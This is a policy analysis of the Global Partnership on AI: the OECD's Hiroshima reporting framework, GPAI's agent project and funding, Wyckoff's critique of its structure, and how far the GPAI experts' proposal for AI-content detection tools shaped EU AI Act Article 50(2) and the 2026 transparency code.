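
### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The reporting framework came from the G7. During Japan's presidency in 2023, the group drew up a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, then asked the OECD for a way to track how those organisations applied it. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, and reports from 25 organisations were published that year, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026.

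Organisations answer questions under seven themes, which cover the code's 11 actions. They explain how they identify and evaluate risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. They also answer questions about transparency, research spending and work on wider human interests. The reports are public, so customers, researchers and competitors can compare them.

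Organisations' answers were difficult to compare in the first version. Version 2.0, from late May 2026, combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each one applies it. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller companies, invited a wider range of businesses in the AI supply chain to take part, and took account of the growing use of AI agents.

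Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, although the rise may partly reflect the simpler form and the wider group of businesses it was meant for. Organisations describe their own practices in these reports. A company can leave out its weak points or decline to take part, so the framework is better at spreading good practice than at finding bad practice. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in a broader analysis.

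### AI agents and the centres' own work

GPAI's project on AI agents is an example of the new way of working. Agents are AI systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The project was already in the draft work plan of November 2024, with the Tokyo centre in charge. The centre and the OECD secretariat then developed it together, and a year later they presented their plans at a workshop of experts, who discussed covering more regions and subjects.

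The Tokyo centre interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries and took its findings to the Plenary in June 2026, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). The OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a paper on how organisations in different regions and industries develop, use and control agents, in September. The paper very probably came from this project, as it also relies on interviews and the OECD labels it as GPAI work.

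Interviews can reveal practical problems that a survey of published research would miss, though people may present their own organisation in a favourable light. A bigger weakness is that the paper appeared 22 months after the project entered the draft work plan, a long time in a fast-moving field.

The centres' own projects continued after the merger. CEIMIA reported 35 outputs in the year to March 2025, out of 87 since 2021. Its Weave project publishes electricity data from more than two million British homes so that researchers can study local demand and help operators manage the grid. Britain contributed more than £1.2 million, and people in over 40 countries have downloaded the data.

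The centres' project workshop, first held in Montreal in 2023, is now a yearly event. In May 2026 it took place in Rio de Janeiro, the first time outside the centres' home cities. Participants worked on AI literacy, international cooperation on AI governance, the use of local knowledge in research, and cultural diversity in AI training. Small teams are to turn the results into proposals for the 2027 work plan, which the Plenary will discuss in December 2026, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026).

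### American and Chinese alternatives

The OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member, although the US government has become much more hostile to international organisations. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration opposed international bodies creating AI governance frameworks but supported work among "likeminded nations". In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on the actual harms AI causes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

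GPAI fits this policy better than most international bodies because it cannot impose rules and China is not a member. But the United States could still leave. Nextgov's *US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership* (2026) reported that Washington had left that partnership on grounds of national sovereignty, even though the partnership also creates no legal obligations and the United States had helped to found it. The US government had already withdrawn from 66 other organisations.

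The United States is also building its own coalition, Pax Silica, which is concerned with the supply chains behind AI. It announced an expansion of the group in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Two of them, Brazil and Serbia, are GPAI members, and Serbia co-chaired GPAI in 2025.

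## How much influence has GPAI had?

GPAI has had the most influence by including countries that other AI bodies had left out. Its experts may also have influenced one major law, the EU AI Act, though the evidence is incomplete. There is no clear example of a job that other organisations relied on GPAI to do before the merger, and most of what they use now comes from the OECD.

### Wyckoff's assessment

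Andrew Wyckoff assessed GPAI's first four years in detail in a 2024 essay for Brookings and was mostly critical. He argued that GPAI had the wrong structure, too little reliable money and an unclear mission, and that the merger would fix all three. Wyckoff is a former senior OECD official, so he may have been inclined to favour that organisation.

He criticises GPAI's structure because two countries controlled the substance of its work. The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups, which left other governments, and even the OECD, without a clear way to contribute. Members therefore felt little ownership of the results.

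The same structure made it hard to raise money. Governments can easily pay an international organisation, but Wyckoff writes that giving money to another government's centre is nearly impossible. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

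Wyckoff considers the confusion over GPAI's mission its most basic problem. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere, such as at the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI would supply practical tools. Wyckoff says this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs", which made GPAI less visible.

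Meanwhile, the OECD and its own expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Wyckoff thinks this record drew experts towards the OECD, because they could see their work being used.

He calls GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members its "most demonstrable success", and credits the diplomacy of Canada and France.

### How well the criticism holds up

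Members had more formal power than Wyckoff suggests. Under the 2022 rules, their officials approved every project. The large data justice project began with an expert from South Africa, which was not a member, and CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, reported working with 23 governments. But approving a project is different from running it, and until December 2023 GPAI's only centres were in Canada and France.

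Wyckoff is also too pessimistic about whether governments could fund the centres, since Britain and Singapore gave CEIMIA millions of dollars. GPAI's funding may not have been far below his minimum. Members' contributions to the secretariat could raise about €1.6 million a year, and CEIMIA's seed money and outside funding came to about C$11.2 million over roughly three years, including some projects outside GPAI. The total is around US$4.5 million a year, not counting the Paris centre. However, much of this money was tied to single projects and depended on two governments, so it did not provide the stability Wyckoff had in mind.

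The evidence that the work was useful is weaker. CEIMIA's 50 outputs show that the experts were productive, but not that governments used the results. The centre does track whether others adopt its work, and reported in 2024 that it had met or exceeded the performance and impact targets it had set for itself.

According to GPAI, ministers spoke in February 2026 of its "growing relevance and influence on the global stage" and said it had connected research with policy. They cited the two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, as evidence of growing interest. They did not name a law or policy that GPAI's work had changed.

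The membership figures support Wyckoff's praise, with some qualifications. Fourteen countries chose to join between the launch and the merger, and two more did so in 2026. The other 16 joined automatically because they belonged to the OECD. Senegal is still the only African member. By Wyckoff's account, a looser group formed to support the G7's Hiroshima process had 53 countries by 2024, including Kenya and Nigeria, so GPAI was not the only way to bring more countries into the discussion. GPAI's more distinctive achievement is that countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal now take part in the OECD's AI policy work on nearly the same terms as OECD members.

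Academic research does little to settle these disagreements. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) notes that scholars have mostly discussed what international AI institutions should look like, and cites one survey that found 47 proposals. Natorski concludes that companies, experts and civil society take part in AI diplomacy, but that states still decide the agenda, negotiate the texts and control how they are carried out. This fits Wyckoff's account of the frustrated experts and suggests that GPAI's problem was common.

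### The proposal for AI detection tools

The best case for GPAI's influence on law comes from the responsible AI group's social media project. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, July 2023) proposed a legal rule for the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT. Before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, a company would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect the model's output. It would also have to give the public a free tool for checking whether the model had generated all or part of a given text or image.

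The experts wanted to put this duty on developers because people find it increasingly hard to recognise AI-generated content, and a label can disappear when someone copies the content elsewhere. Teachers, social media companies and ordinary readers would need a tool that doesn't depend on the honesty of the person who posted the material.

Companies could choose the method. One option was a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can recognise. Another was to keep a private log of everything the model produces and check suspect text against it, much as plagiarism software does. The experts thought a log would work better against people who reword AI text to avoid detection.

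Earlier research had provided some evidence that detecting AI-generated text was feasible. Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, researchers tested software for recognising its text. Accuracy was about 95% for texts of around 200 words, but as low as 74% when the model had been adapted to a particular subject.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code completed by independent experts, explains how to comply. It is separate from the EU's code for general-purpose AI models.

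| | GPAI experts' proposal, 2023 | Article 50(2) | EU code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test before release** | Company must demonstrate detection | Not mentioned | Not a condition of release |
| **Marking** | One possible method | Required | Usually signed file data plus a hidden watermark |
| **Detection tool** | Free and public | Output must be detectable, but no public tool is mentioned | Required and normally free, with possible limits on access for text |
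| **Reliability** | High | As far as technically feasible, considering cost | Same legal standard, with more detail |

GPAI experts Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) write in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", was influential in shaping new rules in the EU and the United States. They probably knew which officials had listened to them, but they had an interest in claiming influence, and in discussing the EU's AI Act they do not identify a lawmaker or a draft that used their text. In the American measure they cite, a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked only for reports and guidance on detection. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

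The dates limit how much of the Act could have come from GPAI. The European Parliament had already voted in June 2023 to require disclosure that content from generative models was made by AI. The GPAI report, published a month later, cited that vote, called the Parliament's wording imprecise and recommended an explicit reference to a reliable detection mechanism. The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December, does refer to detection.

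That change is consistent with influence but does not prove it. The Act's introductory text also mentions logging, one of the methods in the GPAI report, but other researchers had proposed it first. Article 50(2) does not include the most demanding part of the experts' proposal, a demonstration before release.

The evidence of influence on the code is stronger. Dino Pedreschi, who co-led the GPAI project, was one of two vice-chairs of the group that drafted the section for AI providers. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must offer a normally free detection tool, which is close to what Pedreschi and his colleagues had asked for. Smaller providers may charge heavy users in some cases, but regulators, journalists and independent researchers always get free access.

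The code also differs from the proposal in important ways. Logging is optional. For ordinary text, the European Commission allows providers to restrict the detector to verified experts, because watermarks are less reliable in such text. The GPAI report focused on text and proposed a detector that everyone could use.

Pedreschi took part as an independent expert and might have been chosen for his university research rather than his work with GPAI. Still, the GPAI project probably had some effect on the code through him. This could matter in practice because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

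If GPAI influenced the EU AI Act, the credit belongs more to its experts than to its member governments. The 2023 report carried a notice that it expressed its contributors' personal opinions, and it proposed legislation, which several governments had wanted to keep out of GPAI's work. The OECD's influence on the Act is much easier to establish, since the Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

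### One body among many

GPAI is part of what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies that work on the same subject with none in charge of the others. The one for AI also includes the OECD, the G7, several UN agencies, national AI safety institutes and a series of summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has also produced a binding treaty on AI.

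*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which Wyckoff co-wrote, defends this arrangement. It argues that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for one central body to handle. With several bodies, governments can try different approaches, and if one body fails or becomes deadlocked, work continues elsewhere. Ideas can also spread from small groups to larger ones. In his own essay, Wyckoff gives the example of G7 discussions in 2016 and 2017 that led to the OECD AI Principles, which became the basis for the G20's principles and for GPAI.

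The paper compares this system to the internet, which works without a central governing body. It acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI raises much broader questions of public policy than internet addresses and technical standards do.

Critics of the arrangement want more central control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Overlapping bodies also burden governments, because each one needs money, staff and delegates, which is a particular problem for poorer countries. Natorski writes that despite the large number of AI initiatives, only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important ones. Governments can also take an issue to whichever body is most likely to agree with them.

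GPAI's history supports parts of both arguments. Its experts could publish a legislative proposal that governments might not have approved at the OECD. But its meetings duplicated the OECD's, which was one reason for the merger. Overlap seems most useful when the bodies have different members, powers or methods. Before the merger, GPAI differed from the OECD mainly in its independent experts, its practical projects and a few additional countries, and these differences were not enough to keep it separate.

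### China's absence

Without China, GPAI cannot produce an agreement that covers all the leading AI developers. Kerry and colleagues point out that rules on military AI, for example, depend on the United States and China agreeing first. GPAI does not work on defence, but the same difficulty applies to any safety rule that companies might see as a competitive disadvantage.

GPAI also lost access to relevant Chinese experience. When its experts proposed detection tools in 2023, China had already adopted a law requiring providers to mark AI-generated content. Knott and colleagues discussed that law and saw some common ground between Chinese, European and American proposals. They thought a broad international agreement would be the best way to introduce their rule, but GPAI had no Chinese officials to negotiate with.

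The main benefit of leaving China out was that GPAI's members shared a political basis. Knott and colleagues noted that China's draft rules for generative AI required content to reflect "core values of socialism", a level of state control they considered unacceptable in the West. Members that agree on human rights and free expression do not have to settle such differences before working on a technical problem. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI to come from like-minded alliances, because broader groups have less in common. They describe cooperation between the United States and China as tentative and narrow.

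It is less clear that GPAI made good use of this advantage, since its members disagreed in Belgrade over UNESCO's AI ethics text and later admitted Saudi Arabia. Working in a like-minded group also did not have to exclude China from all later work, since China endorsed the G20's version of the OECD AI Principles.

### Who does the scientific assessment now?

Other bodies have taken over the scientific assessment that Canada and France first intended for GPAI.

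The first is the group that writes the International AI Safety Report. The British government set up the group after hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-wrote the GPAI detection proposal. The group published its first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The reports review research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The 2025 report found that developers still understood little about how their own models work, which makes the models' behaviour hard to predict or correct.

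The UN's scientific panel, which presented its first annual report in the summer of 2026, has a broader subject and more international authority. It lacks American support but, unlike GPAI, belongs to an organisation that includes China.

GPAI still publishes research, such as the 2026 paper on AI agents, but ministers did not name a regular assessment of the whole field among their priorities that year. A third such report would also be hard to justify when two already exist. GPAI may be more useful in helping governments apply the findings, which is closer to the role the United States wanted for it.

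### GPAI's effect since the merger

Since July 2024, GPAI's influence has been difficult to distinguish from the OECD's because they share a secretariat, a budget and several projects. If a government uses the OECD's AI policy database to write a law, both organisations can claim credit, although the OECD might have provided the same database without GPAI.

GPAI's own contribution would be easier to see in work that depended on its additional members, experts or centres. One possible example is the new AI policy toolkit, which GPAI is developing with countries and organisations outside its membership. If Indian or Senegalese officials changed the toolkit's advice, and other governments then followed it, GPAI would have had an effect that the OECD alone probably would not have had. GPAI's contribution might also be visible in the centres' affiliated projects, because the centres run them separately.
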